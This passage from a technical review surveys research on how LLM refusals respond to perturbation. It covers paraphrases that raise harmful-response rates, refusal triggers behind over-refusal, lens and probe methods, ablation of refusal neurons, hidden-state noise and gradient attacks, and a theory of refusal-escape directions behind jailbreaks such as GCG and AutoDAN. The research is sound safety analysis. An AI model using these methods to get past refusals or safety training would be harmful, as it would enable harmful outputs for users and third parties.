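estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) ] × h(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to x_k are the sampled responses, p and q are the probabilities that the target model and the second model assign to a response, and h is 1 if a judge model grades that response as harmful and 0 otherwise.

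Suppose the target gives a single harmful response once in 10,000 samples, and the second model gives it once in ten. In 500 samples from the second model, it appears about 50 times. Each appearance counts for 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001, which is the target's true rate. Direct sampling would need 10,000 responses to see it once on average. In practice, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The estimate is correct on average as long as the second model can produce every response the target can, but a single estimate may be too low if the second model rarely produces some kind of harmful response.

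Angell and colleagues then asked Grok-3 for 25 ordinary paraphrases of each query. It refused to paraphrase four queries, which left 309. The probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest of the 25 paraphrases.

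The smallest estimates are uncertain, because direct sampling can't check a probability far below one in 10,000. A few rewrites also changed the request. One query was about how to confront a neighbour and beat him up, and its rewrite left out the beating. For 100 queries, the researchers therefore sampled 100 new responses to the original and to the riskiest rewrite.

| Model | Original drew a harmful response | Riskiest rewrite did |
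|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

These new responses were not used to choose the rewrite, so the increase is not just the result of picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates. But it is the increase for the worst of 25 wordings, and a typical paraphrase would change the risk less.

### Does instability concentrate near the boundary?

Switches between refusing and answering are most common for prompts that a model sometimes answers. In each of the four models Larsen tested, prompts with higher compliance rates got less consistent labels (correlations of −0.47 to −0.70). Labels were least consistent for requests for copyrighted text, where the most common label covered 57% of responses on average, compared with 99% for requests about self-harm.

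This fits the diagnostic idea, but it would happen even if the model were equally sensitive to rewording everywhere. If a model refuses a prompt with probability p, the chance that 20 independent responses include both refusals and non-refusals is 1 − p²⁰ − (1 − p)²⁰, which is 18% when p is 0.99 and almost 100% when p is 0.5. A model is more sensitive near the refusal boundary only if rewording changes the log-odds of refusal more for prompts near the boundary than for prompts far from it.

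The tail-risk results suggest that log-odds can also change greatly far from the boundary. In the Phi-4 example, the log-odds of a harmful response rose by about 12, enough to raise a probability from 50% to over 99.999%. Saturation can therefore hide a large effect of rewording a plain harmful prompt.

Zhang and colleagues made similar edits to several classes of prompt.

| Input class | Edit | Change in refusal rate |
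|---|---|---|
| Benign | add an alarming word | up 37 points (one model) |
| Borderline | replace one suspicious word with a synonym | down 3 to 28 points |
| Plain harmful | replace one suspicious word with a synonym | down 8 to 23 points |

Rewording had about the same effect on borderline and harmful prompts, although the model had originally refused all of them. For a quarter of the harmful prompts, there was no synonym without a harmful association. The responses' harmfulness rose by at most 0.04, so the model may have replaced some refusals with mild or evasive answers. The result for benign prompts does not test paraphrasing, because adding a word changes the prompt rather than rewording it. In nearly all the resulting refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request.

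*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that a Qwen model refused 100% of harmful prompts, whether or not they contained typical trigger words. But a small effect would not show up at a 100% refusal rate, and the words did make a small difference in a second model, which refused only 63% of plain harmful prompts.

### Why models refuse harmless prompts

The same Qwen model refused 59% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming. A classifier applied to its hidden states gave these prompts an average harmfulness score of 0.23, compared with 0.98 for harmful prompts, so something other than recognized harm must contribute to the refusals.

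*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* traces refusals of harmless prompts to the training data. A harmful training prompt also contains harmless material, and training pairs all of it with a refusal. If a prompt asks how to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents, the model can learn to associate cabinets, documents and offices with refusing. The paper calls these cues refusal triggers. To extract them, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep the rest, which turned this example into a question about retrieving documents legally.

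They then tuned a version of Llama 3 that refused almost nothing, giving refusals 20% of the weight in training and ordinary instructions 80%.

| Test prompt | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompt with the harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| The same content in other words | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Rewritten freely | 2.0% | 45.4% |

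Rewording alone barely changed the average refusal rate, although individual prompts may have flipped in both directions. The rate fell mainly as the content moved away from the training prompts, so the model seems to have learned to refuse something broader than particular words. The pattern was similar in the hidden states of another model, Llama 2, where refused benign prompts lay closer to the triggers than accepted ones did.

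The researchers tested this explanation more directly by changing the training data. They replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless prompts built from the triggers and paired with helpful answers. Refusals on a difficult set of borderline prompts fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, while the share of harmful requests the model answered in one test set rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The researchers identified refusals by keyword search, so the rates are approximate.

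### Do paraphrases and gradients measure the same thing?

A gradient describes very small steps in embedding space, but even a one-word paraphrase is a large step. If two token embeddings have the same length and lie at right angles, the distance between them is 1.4 times that length. This is 28 times the largest change allowed in the adversarial training of LLaMA-2 described earlier. Synonyms may lie closer together, but probably not close enough to fall within that limit. Adding or removing a word also shifts every later token to a new position, so the two prompts no longer match up coordinate by coordinate.

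The two measurements could therefore disagree. A gradient may be steep in a direction that no synonym swap would move the prompt, or nearly flat at a prompt where changing one word would change whether the model refuses.

The closest evidence that the two agree is the correlation, described earlier, between Liu and Chu's index and a measure of prompt sensitivity. But Liu and Chu compared models within four families of only two or three members each, and they used multiple-choice questions and general instructions instead of harmful requests. Their index also includes how far the paraphrase moved the hidden state, so the correlation doesn't show that the gradient alone would predict anything. That distance is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. Typing errors moved the hidden states further than synonyms did, because they change how the text splits into tokens. Some jailbreak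 defences rely on random character changes of this kind.

Zhang and colleagues measured how far each word replacement moved the hidden state along a direction associated with refusal. Across individual prompts, this movement correlated with the change in refusal rate at 0.31 to 0.80, depending on the model. Scores for the same words averaged over other prompts barely predicted the size of the effect (−0.05 to 0.16), so the effect of a synonym depends heavily on the prompt around it. A gradient also depends on the surrounding prompt, but Zhang and colleagues measured full replacements rather than gradients.

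Researchers could directly test whether gradients predict the effect of swapping in a synonym, using replacements that keep the number of tokens the same. For each replacement, they would multiply the gradient of the refusal log-odds by the change in embeddings, then compare this predicted effect with the measured one. If the two agreed, a single backward pass could estimate the effects of many synonyms without sampling responses to each.

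## Which layers and neurons make refusal sensitive to perturbation?

The measurements so far treat a model as a single function from prompt to response. Other methods try to locate the layers where a harmful request starts to affect the upcoming response, the neurons that produce the refusal, and the layers where noise can prevent one. These methods don't all identify the same location, partly because some measure whether a model recognizes harm and others measure how it words a refusal, and a model can do one without the other.

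### The Jacobian lens

A hidden state is a vector of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to translate such a vector into words that it disposes the model to say, now or later in the text. The lens works in three steps:

1. Choose a layer and calculate the Jacobian of the final layer's state with respect to the state at that layer. This covers the effect of each token's state on its own position and on every later one.
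2. Average these Jacobians over token positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text, which gives one matrix J for the layer.
3. Multiply a hidden state h by J, normalize the result, and use the model's own output matrix W to turn it into a probability for every token.

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm(J h) )

The reading is the list of tokens with the highest probabilities. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the readings included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the response. An older method, the logit lens, omits J and applies W directly to the hidden state. It assumes all layers use the same coordinates, and its readings of earlier layers are mostly uninterpretable.

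Averaging separates a general disposition to say a word from the use of that word in one context. It also makes J the same for every prompt. If the lens gives different readings for a harmful prompt and a benign one, their hidden states differ, but the output may be equally sensitive to small changes in either state. Averaging can also hide sensitivity. Suppose a step in some direction raises the score for "sorry" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is zero, although the output is sensitive to that step in every context.

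Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens gives noisy readings in roughly the first third of the network and mostly shows the next token in the last few layers. It also covers only concepts that have their own token. Within these limits, they found a clear effect of post-training. In the tuned model, reactions such as safety concerns appear in the readings while the model is still processing the user's message.

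### Comparing harmful and safe prompts

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, turned the lens into a test called JADR (Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition). They took the reading at the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed the whole request but before it begins to answer. The harmful prompts were the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. The safe prompts were 320 borderline requests, 250 from XSTest and 70 from a similar set called OKTest.

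For each prompt, they take the top 100 tokens at every layer, count those that belong to a fixed list of 170 safety words, and add up the counts over all layers. The result T leads to a score for the model:

recognition AUC = probability that T is higher for a random harmful prompt than for a random safe one

An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The table also gives the layer with the highest AUC and the model's responses to the harmful prompts. The layer totals leave out the final layer.

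| Model | Recognition AUC | Peak layer | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 25 of 41 | 2.2% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 26 of 35 | 6.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 26 of 35 | 4.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 21 of 35 | 34.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 17 of 27 | 20.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with refusal removed | 0.593 | 4 of 35 | 90.4% | 0% |

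The peak layers make the location look more precise than it is, because the AUC at the peak is only slightly higher than in many other layers. In every model except the last, the AUC stays near 0.5 in the early layers, rises sharply, and then remains between about 0.9 and 0.98 for much of the network. In Qwen3-4B, 18 of the 35 layers have an AUC more than 0.2 away from chance. The lens therefore shows roughly where the difference between harmful and safe prompts becomes readable.

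The 34.5% figure is weak evidence that the version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training recognizes danger and gives harmful answers anyway. Its developers rewarded it for being both safe and helpful, and penalized unnecessary refusals. It responds to harmful requests by pointing out that they are illegal and suggesting something else. A keyword search finds no refusals in such responses, and Prosvirnin and colleagues suspect that the grader misclassifies the long alternative as harmful instructions.

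They also measured the models after compressing their weights to 8 or 4 bits each, which perturbs the weights instead of the input. With 8 bits, the AUC changed by at most 0.011. With 4 bits, it fell by 0.041 in Qwen3-1.7B, but the share of harmful answers on these prompts also fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%.

### Recognized harm or a planned refusal?

A high AUC could reflect recognized harm, a planned refusal, or both, because the list of safety words contains "cannot" and "apologize" as well as "dangerous" and "harmful". A model that is about to refuse will represent "cannot" and "apologize" whether or not it also represents the harm. Even "illegal" is ambiguous, since the model with extra safety training uses that word at the start of its responses.

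This matters most for the last model in the table, whose weights were edited to remove the direction in the hidden states through which refusal normally works. Harmful prompts produced an average of 442 safety words in the original Qwen3-4B and about 19 in the edited model. Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that safety has broken down in the model's representations and not just in its responses. But an edit that stops a model from preparing an apology would remove many of the listed words even if the model represented harm as well as before. Counting danger words and refusal words separately would help distinguish these explanations, and the researchers could do this with the tokens they have already stored.

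Linear probes suggest that hidden states can carry information about harm that the lens misses. In *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, Mosafer trained these simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from safe ones by their hidden states. The best probe had an AUC of at least 0.994 in each of ten models, five of them base models, while the lens had AUCs between 0.39 and 0.94 on the same models. This fits the earlier evidence that pretrained models can already recognize harmfulness.

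The harmful and safe prompts came from different collections, though, so the probes could have partly relied on differences in length or style. The minimally edited unsafe prompts in XSTest would be a harder test.

Two models can also refuse equally often but have different hidden states. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen1.5 models at each of three sizes. One copy received safety training, and the other was trained on 1,000 harmful examples before receiving the same safety training. Both copies had attack success rates near zero on HarmBench, another test set of harmful requests.

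The researchers then applied the Jacobian lens at four points in each response and had a judge model count the words in the top 20 that named a harmful goal or a means to it. The copies with previous harmful training had higher counts on average at every model size. The gap was close to zero at the first layer and larger in the middle and later layers. It was largest in the 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.106 words per reading, or about one extra word in every nine or ten readings. When both copies later received the same harmful training, the previously exposed copies initially became unsafe faster. So models can give the same refusals while their internal content differs slightly, and this difference seems related to how durable the refusals are under further training.

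### Does tuning strengthen the path from harm to output?

Information about harm can affect the output only if later layers carry it there. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* measures this with **transport amplification**. At each layer, Mosafer subtracts the average hidden state for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones and scales the difference to length 1. This gives a harm direction d. The amplification compares its effect on the logits with the effect of 64 random directions v:

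A = ‖W J d‖ / median of ‖W J v‖

Transport amplification is the sensitivity along a given direction divided by the sensitivity along a typical direction. In the earlier two-input example, the amplification would be 3/2.24, or 1.34, for a harm direction along the first input and 0.45 for one along the second. The measure covers changes in all logits, so a high value doesn't imply that the affected words are refusals.

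If tuning made the output depend more on harm, both the recognition AUC and the amplification should be higher in tuned models than in their base models. Mosafer compared four pairs of small models and fitted each lens three to five times with different random seeds. The number after ± is the standard deviation across seeds.

| Model pair | AUC, base | AUC, tuned | Change in AUC | Change in peak amplification |
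|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.697 | 0.581 | −0.116 ± 0.105 | +0.01 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.485 | 0.467 | −0.018 ± 0.167 | −0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.665 | 0.564 | −0.100 ± 0.039 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.530 | 0.790 | +0.260 ± 0.131 | −0.36 |

Recognition rose only in the largest pair, and this is the only result that does not depend on the choice of words. When Mosafer recalculated the scores with 200 random halves of the word list, the tuned 1.5B model scored higher in its pair every time, while the order within each of the other pairs held in only 54 to 109 of the 200 cases. Peak amplification did not clearly rise in any pair, and it fell in the largest.

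Two larger pairs also had higher AUCs after tuning, rising from 0.903 to 0.954 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.582 to 0.965 for Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma base model's low score means that size alone does not make harm readable through the lens. But only the tuned models received their prompts in a chat template, so the format could account for some of the increase.

Mosafer avoided this problem in a second experiment by training the four base models with DPO on 2,424 refusal pairs and measuring each model the same way before and after. In the 0.5B model, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 5% to 96%, while the recognition AUC fell from 0.728 to 0.541, which is close to chance. The AUC rose by 0.02 to 0.10 in the other three models.

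The fall in the 0.5B model comes from a single training run and held with only 105 of the 200 random halves of the word list, so it could easily be an accident of the list. The rise in refusals does not depend on the list, and it shows that a model can learn to refuse almost everything harmful without a high AUC. After training, the 1.5B model refused 99% of harmful prompts with an AUC of only 0.634. JADR would give that model a poor score for recognizing danger.

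Amplification is also a weak indicator of where recognition happens. Across the layers of each tuned model, its correlation with the AUC was between −0.03 and +0.29. Mosafer then tested for a causal role by moving hidden states along the harm direction. At the layer where amplification peaked in the tuned 1.5B model, adding the direction lowered the AUC from 0.787 to 0.761, and subtracting it raised the AUC to 0.807. Across layers, the correlation between the size of this effect and amplification was −0.47. Mosafer concludes that the amplification profile describes the network but doesn't identify the layers that cause recognition.

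The steering test can't determine the causal role, because adding the same vector to harmful and safe prompts shifts both groups in the same direction, and the AUC depends on the difference between them. Measuring how the shift changes the refusal rate would test that role more directly.

### Fifty neurons that control the wording of refusals

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for individual neurons in the MLPs. They start from a refusal gap, a version of the logit gap described earlier that averages the logits in each set of tokens. To find the neurons behind it, they run each prompt through the model twice, once as written and once with letters swapped in its harmful keyword. A neuron's score for one prompt is

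score = c × Δa

where Δa is the change in the neuron's activation between the two runs, and c is how much one unit of activation adds directly to the refusal gap. The weights determine c, so no backward pass is necessary. For example, a neuron with c = 0.5 whose activation falls by 2 scores −1. One with c = 0.01 whose activation falls by 10 scores only −0.1, because it reacts strongly but barely affects the refusal gap.

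They used 16 harmful prompts to select the 50 highest-ranked of the 350,208 neurons in Qwen3-4B. Setting these to zero reduced the refusal gap by 64%, while zeroing 50 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. On 200 new prompts from HarmBench, the reduction was 57%. When they copied the selected neurons' activations from a harmful prompt into the model as it processed benign prompts, it refused all six they tried.

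The neurons had little influence on whether the model helped with harmful requests. Without them, the form of the response changed for 80% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. In 57% of cases, the model replaced a standard refusal such as "I'm unable to assist with that request" with a warning that the request was illegal and unethical. It complied only three times, each time with disclaimers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control a superficial refusal template and that the underlying behavior is more robust. They attribute the warnings to pretraining, although the model could also have learned them in later safety training.

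A separate result in the paper looks less reassuring. The model had refused 14 of the 16 original prompts, and removing the neurons turned 12 of those refusals into what the paper counts as compliance. This test used only the first 60 tokens of each response, so it may have counted warnings as compliance. The result depends heavily on how compliance is defined, as the difference between 12 of 14 and 3 of 520 shows.

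Sensitivity measurements that rely on the first token can be misleading, because a perturbation can change the refusal gap greatly while the model remains unwilling to help. On unmodified models, the sign of the gap matched the actual response for 94% to 100% of harmful prompts. But a response that opens with "This is illegal" starts with a token from neither of the sets used to compute the gap. Researchers have to check the full response to detect a real safety failure.

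The 50 neurons are in layers 29 to 35 of 36 partly because of how the method scores neurons. It counts only a neuron's direct effect on the output, so a neuron in an early layer, which acts mostly through later layers, can matter a great deal and still get a low score. Liu and colleagues applied the same method to language choice, factual recall and arithmetic, and again found neurons almost exclusively in the last few layers, but removing those neurons had no effect. Neurons for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claim, were more widely spread, across layers 20 to 35.

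Other models didn't have the same concentrated group. Removing the top 50 neurons reduced the refusal gap by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 3 4B, but didn't reduce it in Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 9B refused 96% of the harmful prompts in the JADR experiment, so it has a mechanism for refusing that the two-pass score doesn't find. In Llama-3.1-8B, ranking neurons by gradients gave a 43% reduction, compared with 30% for the two-pass score. Liu and colleagues also cite work on Llama 2 in which disabling a single attention head raised the attack success rate from 4% to 64%, so searching only the MLPs may miss important parts of the mechanism.

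Finding the neurons that produce a refusal also doesn't reveal which weights safety training changed. Liu and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and all weight changes above their threshold were in the attention blocks. The 50 neurons are in the MLPs, so none of them overlapped with these changes. Liu and colleagues suggest that training changed the attention blocks so that they send safety signals through neurons that already existed. Jain's account of the synthetic model focused instead on changes to MLP weights, and changes below the threshold in Qwen could still matter.

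### Noise at each layer

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how well refusals withstand noise in the hidden states. They tested 12 open models on 100 harmful requests, adding noise to one layer at a time, and used a judge model to decide whether each response was harmful. Their main measure is the share of requests that got a harmful response in at least one of these single-layer tests.

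| Model | Harmful with noise in at least one layer | Harmful with noise in the single worst layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 99% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 96% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 96% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 89% | 45% |

By the first measure, tuned models are hardly more robust than base models. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training changes a model's outputs but leaves its internal representations fragile. By the second measure, the tuned model was more robust, at least for Llama, where it failed on 41% of requests at its worst layer and the base model failed on 69%.

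The first measure hides this difference because it uses the worst layer for each request. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so every request has 32 chances to fail. If noise caused a harmful response 10% of the time at each layer, independently, 97% of requests would fail at least once. At 30% per layer, practically all of them would. A threefold difference in robustness would then appear as only three percentage points. In the real models, failures are not independent, because the same requests tend to fail at several layers, but the measure still shrinks differences near 100%.

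The noise is also large, although Gu and colleagues describe the shifts as minor. They scale it to have the same mean and standard deviation as the entries of the hidden state, which gives it the same length as the hidden state. If the mean is close to zero, a random vector of that length is almost at right angles to the state, and adding it turns the state by about 45 degrees. The noise is about 20 times as large, relative to the vector it is added to, as the limit in the adversarial training of LLaMA-2 described earlier, and it could easily push a hidden state out of its stable region.

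The experiment therefore shows that refusals often fail under a large random disturbance, but it doesn't measure the slope of the output near the original state. Repeating it with noise of 1%, 5% and 20% of the state's length would show where failures begin. Testing other abilities under the same noise would also help, because if the noise ruined arithmetic at the same layers, refusal would not be unusually fragile.

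The most vulnerable layers are hard to identify. Gu and colleagues built a test set from cases where noise had already produced a harmful response. In tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the worst layer was layer 17, with a failure rate of 35%, but both neighbouring layers had the same rate. The worst layer was layer 14 of 28 in tuned Qwen2.5-7B and layer 9 in tuned Llama-3.2-3B. In all three pairs of base and tuned models, the worst layer came earlier in the tuned model. This could be chance, since the peaks are so flat and there are only three pairs. The worst layer moved again when the researchers trained the models to withstand noise.

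### Do the methods agree on a location?

The table compares the locations for tuned models as a share of the network's depth.

| Study | Measurement | Model | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Worst layer for noise | Qwen2.5-7B | 50% |
| Gu and colleagues | Worst layer for noise | Llama-3.1-8B | 53% |
| Yang and colleagues | Largest difference in harmful concepts | Qwen1.5-4B | about 50% |
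| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Highest recognition AUC | Gemma 2 9B | 61% |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Highest recognition AUC | Qwen3-4B | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues | Neurons for the refusal template | Qwen3-4B | last 20% |

Qwen3-4B is the only model in the table that appears in two of the studies. In this model, the difference between harmful and safe prompts is readable before the layers that contain the 50 neurons. This order is consistent with the model first representing the harm and then composing a refusal, but the two methods would tend to produce it anyway, because the lens gives poor readings in the first third of the network and the two-pass score is biased toward the last layers.

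Adding noise can't locate the mechanism very precisely either. A disturbance halfway through the network also changes the input to every later layer, including those that produce the refusal. If the model then fails to refuse, the cause could be lost information about harm, a broken link between that information and the refusal, or general damage to later processing. Differences between models add to the uncertainty, as they did in Weng's comparison of base and tuned models.

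The evidence that recognizing harm and producing a refusal are different processes is stronger than the evidence that each has a fixed place in the network. Linear probes separated harmful from safe prompts in base models without safety training. The DPO experiment produced near-universal refusal with little readable recognition of harm, and Qwen3-4B continued to warn about harm after losing its usual refusal template. Researchers could use sensitivity to distinguish the two processes directly by adding increasing amounts of noise at one layer and tracking a probe's harm score and the log-odds of refusal in later layers. If refusal collapsed while the probe still detected harm, the weak point would be the link between recognition and refusal.

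## Can a model be insensitive in most directions and still be jailbroken?

A model can be insensitive to nearly every small change to a prompt and still be jailbroken by one particular change of the same size. This is normal for functions with tens of thousands of inputs, because a random change is spread over all the coordinates and so has only a small component in the direction that affects the output most. An attacker can concentrate the change in that direction.

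### Typical steps and worst-case steps

For the 100-token prompt used earlier, a random step typically changed a score by 1/640 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. A 20-token prompt with 4,096 numbers per token has 81,920 coordinates, so the fraction is 1/√81,920, or about 1/286.

Suppose the log-odds of refusal are 6.9, a probability of 99.9%, and the gradient norm is 10. If the gradient stays constant, a step of 0.69 in the right direction reaches the boundary. A random step of that length typically changes the log-odds by 0.024. The largest change among a million such steps is about 0.12, so an evaluator who tried them all would see the probability of refusal stay at about 99.9%.

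For one smooth score and very small steps, the average does determine the worst case, because the largest change is 286 times the typical change. But this multiplier grows with prompt length, so if a 20-token and a 2,000-token prompt have the same average sensitivity, the longer one has a worst case ten times as large. The multiplier also stops working once the steps are long enough for the slope to change.

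Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied how long a step in input space must be to flip a classifier's decision. If the decision boundary is nearly flat, a step in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest step that flips the decision, where d is the number of input coordinates. An attacker who can choose the best step within a random subspace of m dimensions needs one √(d/m) times as long as the shortest. An attacker who controls only 1% of the dimensions can therefore flip the decision with a step 10 times as long as the shortest.

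How much more robust a classifier is to random noise than to the worst step depends on how one defines robustness to noise. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs was at least 15 times as robust to random noise as to the worst step. This bound is lower than 50, the square root of the number of inputs, because the definition allowed noise to flip only 1% of decisions, so the few most harmful draws determined how large the noise could be.

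The formula matched the image classifiers that Fawzi and colleagues tested, but their proof requires a very flat boundary. For a single random direction among 81,920 coordinates, the boundary may bend no more sharply than a sphere whose radius is more than 17 million times the input's distance from the boundary. No one has shown that refusal boundaries are this flat, and the narrow pockets around GCG prompts suggest that some are not.

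### Random and directed changes to hidden states

Random steps sometimes break refusals if they are long enough. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random vectors to the hidden states in the middle layer of several tuned models. They used 100 harmful requests, none of which the models answered without the added vectors. With vectors 0.75 times as long as the average hidden state, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer 4.6% of the time. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point, so the noise left its general knowledge mostly intact.

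If the boundary were flat, these rates would imply that a much shorter step in the right direction is enough to cross it. The hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector typically has 1/64 of its length along any given direction. For 4.6% of random vectors to cross the boundary, the boundary would have to be only about 2% of a state's length away. The rate also ranged from 0.1% for the most resistant categories of request to 13% for fraud, which would put the boundary 3.6% away for the most resistant categories and 1.3% away for fraud. The distance an attacker has to cover would then differ less than threefold, even though random noise succeeds 130 times as often for fraud.

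However, the boundary may not be flat over such long steps. Korznikov and colleagues found that the harmful vectors they checked had a cosine similarity near zero with a known refusal direction, and they use this to argue against the idea that the vectors work by suppressing a single refusal direction. But in the flat model, a cosine of about 0.03 would be enough to cross the boundary, so a value near zero doesn't rule the idea out.

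Gu and colleagues compared random and directed changes of the same size. They made the random changes by adding noise to one layer at a time, and the directed changes by using the gradient of the loss on a sentence that begins to comply with the request. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response at the worst layer.

| Model | Random noise | Gradient-based change |
|---|---|---|
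| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 69% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 41% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 55% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 45% | 74% |

The tuned models were safer than their base models under random noise, but under the gradient-based change, tuned Qwen was no safer than its base model and tuned Llama was less safe. In these two pairs, safety training seems to have improved resistance to noise but not to a well-chosen change.

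The comparison is less informative about local slopes, because both kinds of change are about as long as the hidden state, far outside the range where a gradient is accurate. The printed formula also adds the gradient of the loss, and a tiny step in that direction would make the compliant sentence less likely. Either the code differs from the formula or the steps are so long that the sign of the slope hardly matters.

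### Refusal-escape directions

The steepest direction isn't always useful to an attacker. Changing "bomb" to "cake" may quickly move a prompt towards one the model will answer, but the attacker doesn't want a cake recipe. A jailbreak has to change the model's decision while keeping the harmful request.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* builds a theory around this distinction. Let g(x) be the gradient of a score that rises as the model moves from refusing to answering. Let U(x) be the set of input directions that change how the model interprets the harmful meaning of the prompt. The refusal-escape direction is what remains of the gradient after removing the part that lies in U:

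R(x) = g(x) − P(x) g(x)

where P(x) projects a vector onto U(x). If a small step leaves the harmful meaning alone, only its component along R can change the score. In an ideal model, R would be zero for every harmful prompt, because refusal would depend only on the harm.

Suppose a model has two input coordinates, one for how harmful the request is and one for an irrelevant detail, such as a fictional setting. If the gradient of the answering score is (−4, 0.5), the refusal-escape direction is (0, 0.5). When the score must rise by 2 before the model answers, an attacker can move four units along the second coordinate. Training that changed the gradient's first component from −4 to −2 would reduce its norm from about 4.0 to 2.1, but the same four-unit move would still work. A lower gradient norm on harmful prompts is therefore compatible with no improvement against jailbreaks.

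The theory also traces R back through the network. The researchers carry U forward, multiplying it by each layer's Jacobian, and carry the target direction y at the final layer backward. At each layer t, they split the backward vector into a part A that lies in the harm-related subspace and a remainder R. The remainder obeys

Rₜ = Bₜ + Jₜᵀ Rₜ₊₁

The first term, Bₜ, is called leakage and is the part of Jₜᵀ Aₜ₊₁ outside the harm-related subspace at layer t. The recursion starts from the terminal source, the part of y outside the harm-related subspace at the last layer. The sum of all the terms is exactly the refusal-escape direction at the input.

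A single linear layer shows how both sources work. Suppose the layer has the matrix

J = [1 1; 0 1]

and that only the first input coordinate carries harm. The first output coordinate then carries it too, but the layer also adds the second input coordinate to it. If the final decision depends only on the first output, y is (1, 0) and there is no terminal source. Carrying y back gives (1, 1), so the refusal-escape direction is (0, 1). All of it is leakage, because an irrelevant input has mixed with the harm signal. If y is (1, 0.5) instead, the decision also uses an output that has nothing to do with harm. This terminal source contributes another (0, 0.5).

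The researchers group a transformer's leakage by the operation that produces it, which can be attention, an MLP, normalization, or a residual connection that adds a block's output to its input. The terminal source is a fifth contribution.

### Can training remove these directions?

The paper's main theorem concerns a model with no refusal-escape directions anywhere in a region of harmful inputs. Normalization, residual connections and the terminal source generally contribute to R unless the surrounding geometry satisfies exact conditions. According to the theory, the attention blocks and MLPs must cancel those contributions while still producing useful responses to benign inputs.

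The theorem states that no single setting of the weights can do both exactly, unless the two jobs require the same function. It depends on three assumptions:

- Around each harmful input, a subspace captures every direction that changes the model's view of the harm, at least for small steps.
- The harmful and benign inputs lie in one connected region, where all the relevant functions are real-analytic. Such functions are so smooth that their values in any small part of the region determine their values throughout it.
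- The canceling job and the benign job each require one specific function.

The proof follows from the second assumption. If the blocks perform the canceling function exactly on the harmful inputs, they must also perform it on the benign inputs, so they can't perform a different function there.

This rules out exact cancellation but not near-exact cancellation. The refusal curve used earlier, p = 1/(1 + e^(−8s)), is real-analytic, so it can't equal 1 for every s above 1 without equaling 1 everywhere. Yet at s = 1 it is within 0.0004 of 1. The theorem doesn't imply that the remaining refusal-escape direction is large enough to use. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they haven't proved the two functions differ in every real model.

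The third assumption is doubtful as well. A benign question has many acceptable answers, so a model doesn't have to compute one exact function to be helpful. The over-refusal results suggest that the trade-off between safety and usefulness may be real, but the theorem gives no estimate of its size.

### How much of the experimental result follows from the definitions?

The experiments covered five tuned models: Qwen3-4B and 14B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma 3 4B and 12B. The five attacks were GCG, AutoDAN, TAP, GPTFuzzer, and ReNeLLM. GPTFuzzer varies existing jailbreak templates, and ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it in a plausible scenario. The researchers collected 100 pairs of prompts for each combination of model and attack, 2,500 in total. In each pair, the model refused the original request and answered the altered one.

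They aligned the tokens of the two prompts, filled the gaps with placeholders with all-zero embeddings, and moved in a straight line from one prompt to the other. At several points on the line, they calculated what share of the local change towards answering came from the refusal-escape direction. The share was consistently close to 1. They conclude that successful jailbreaks exploit directions already present around the harmful prompt.

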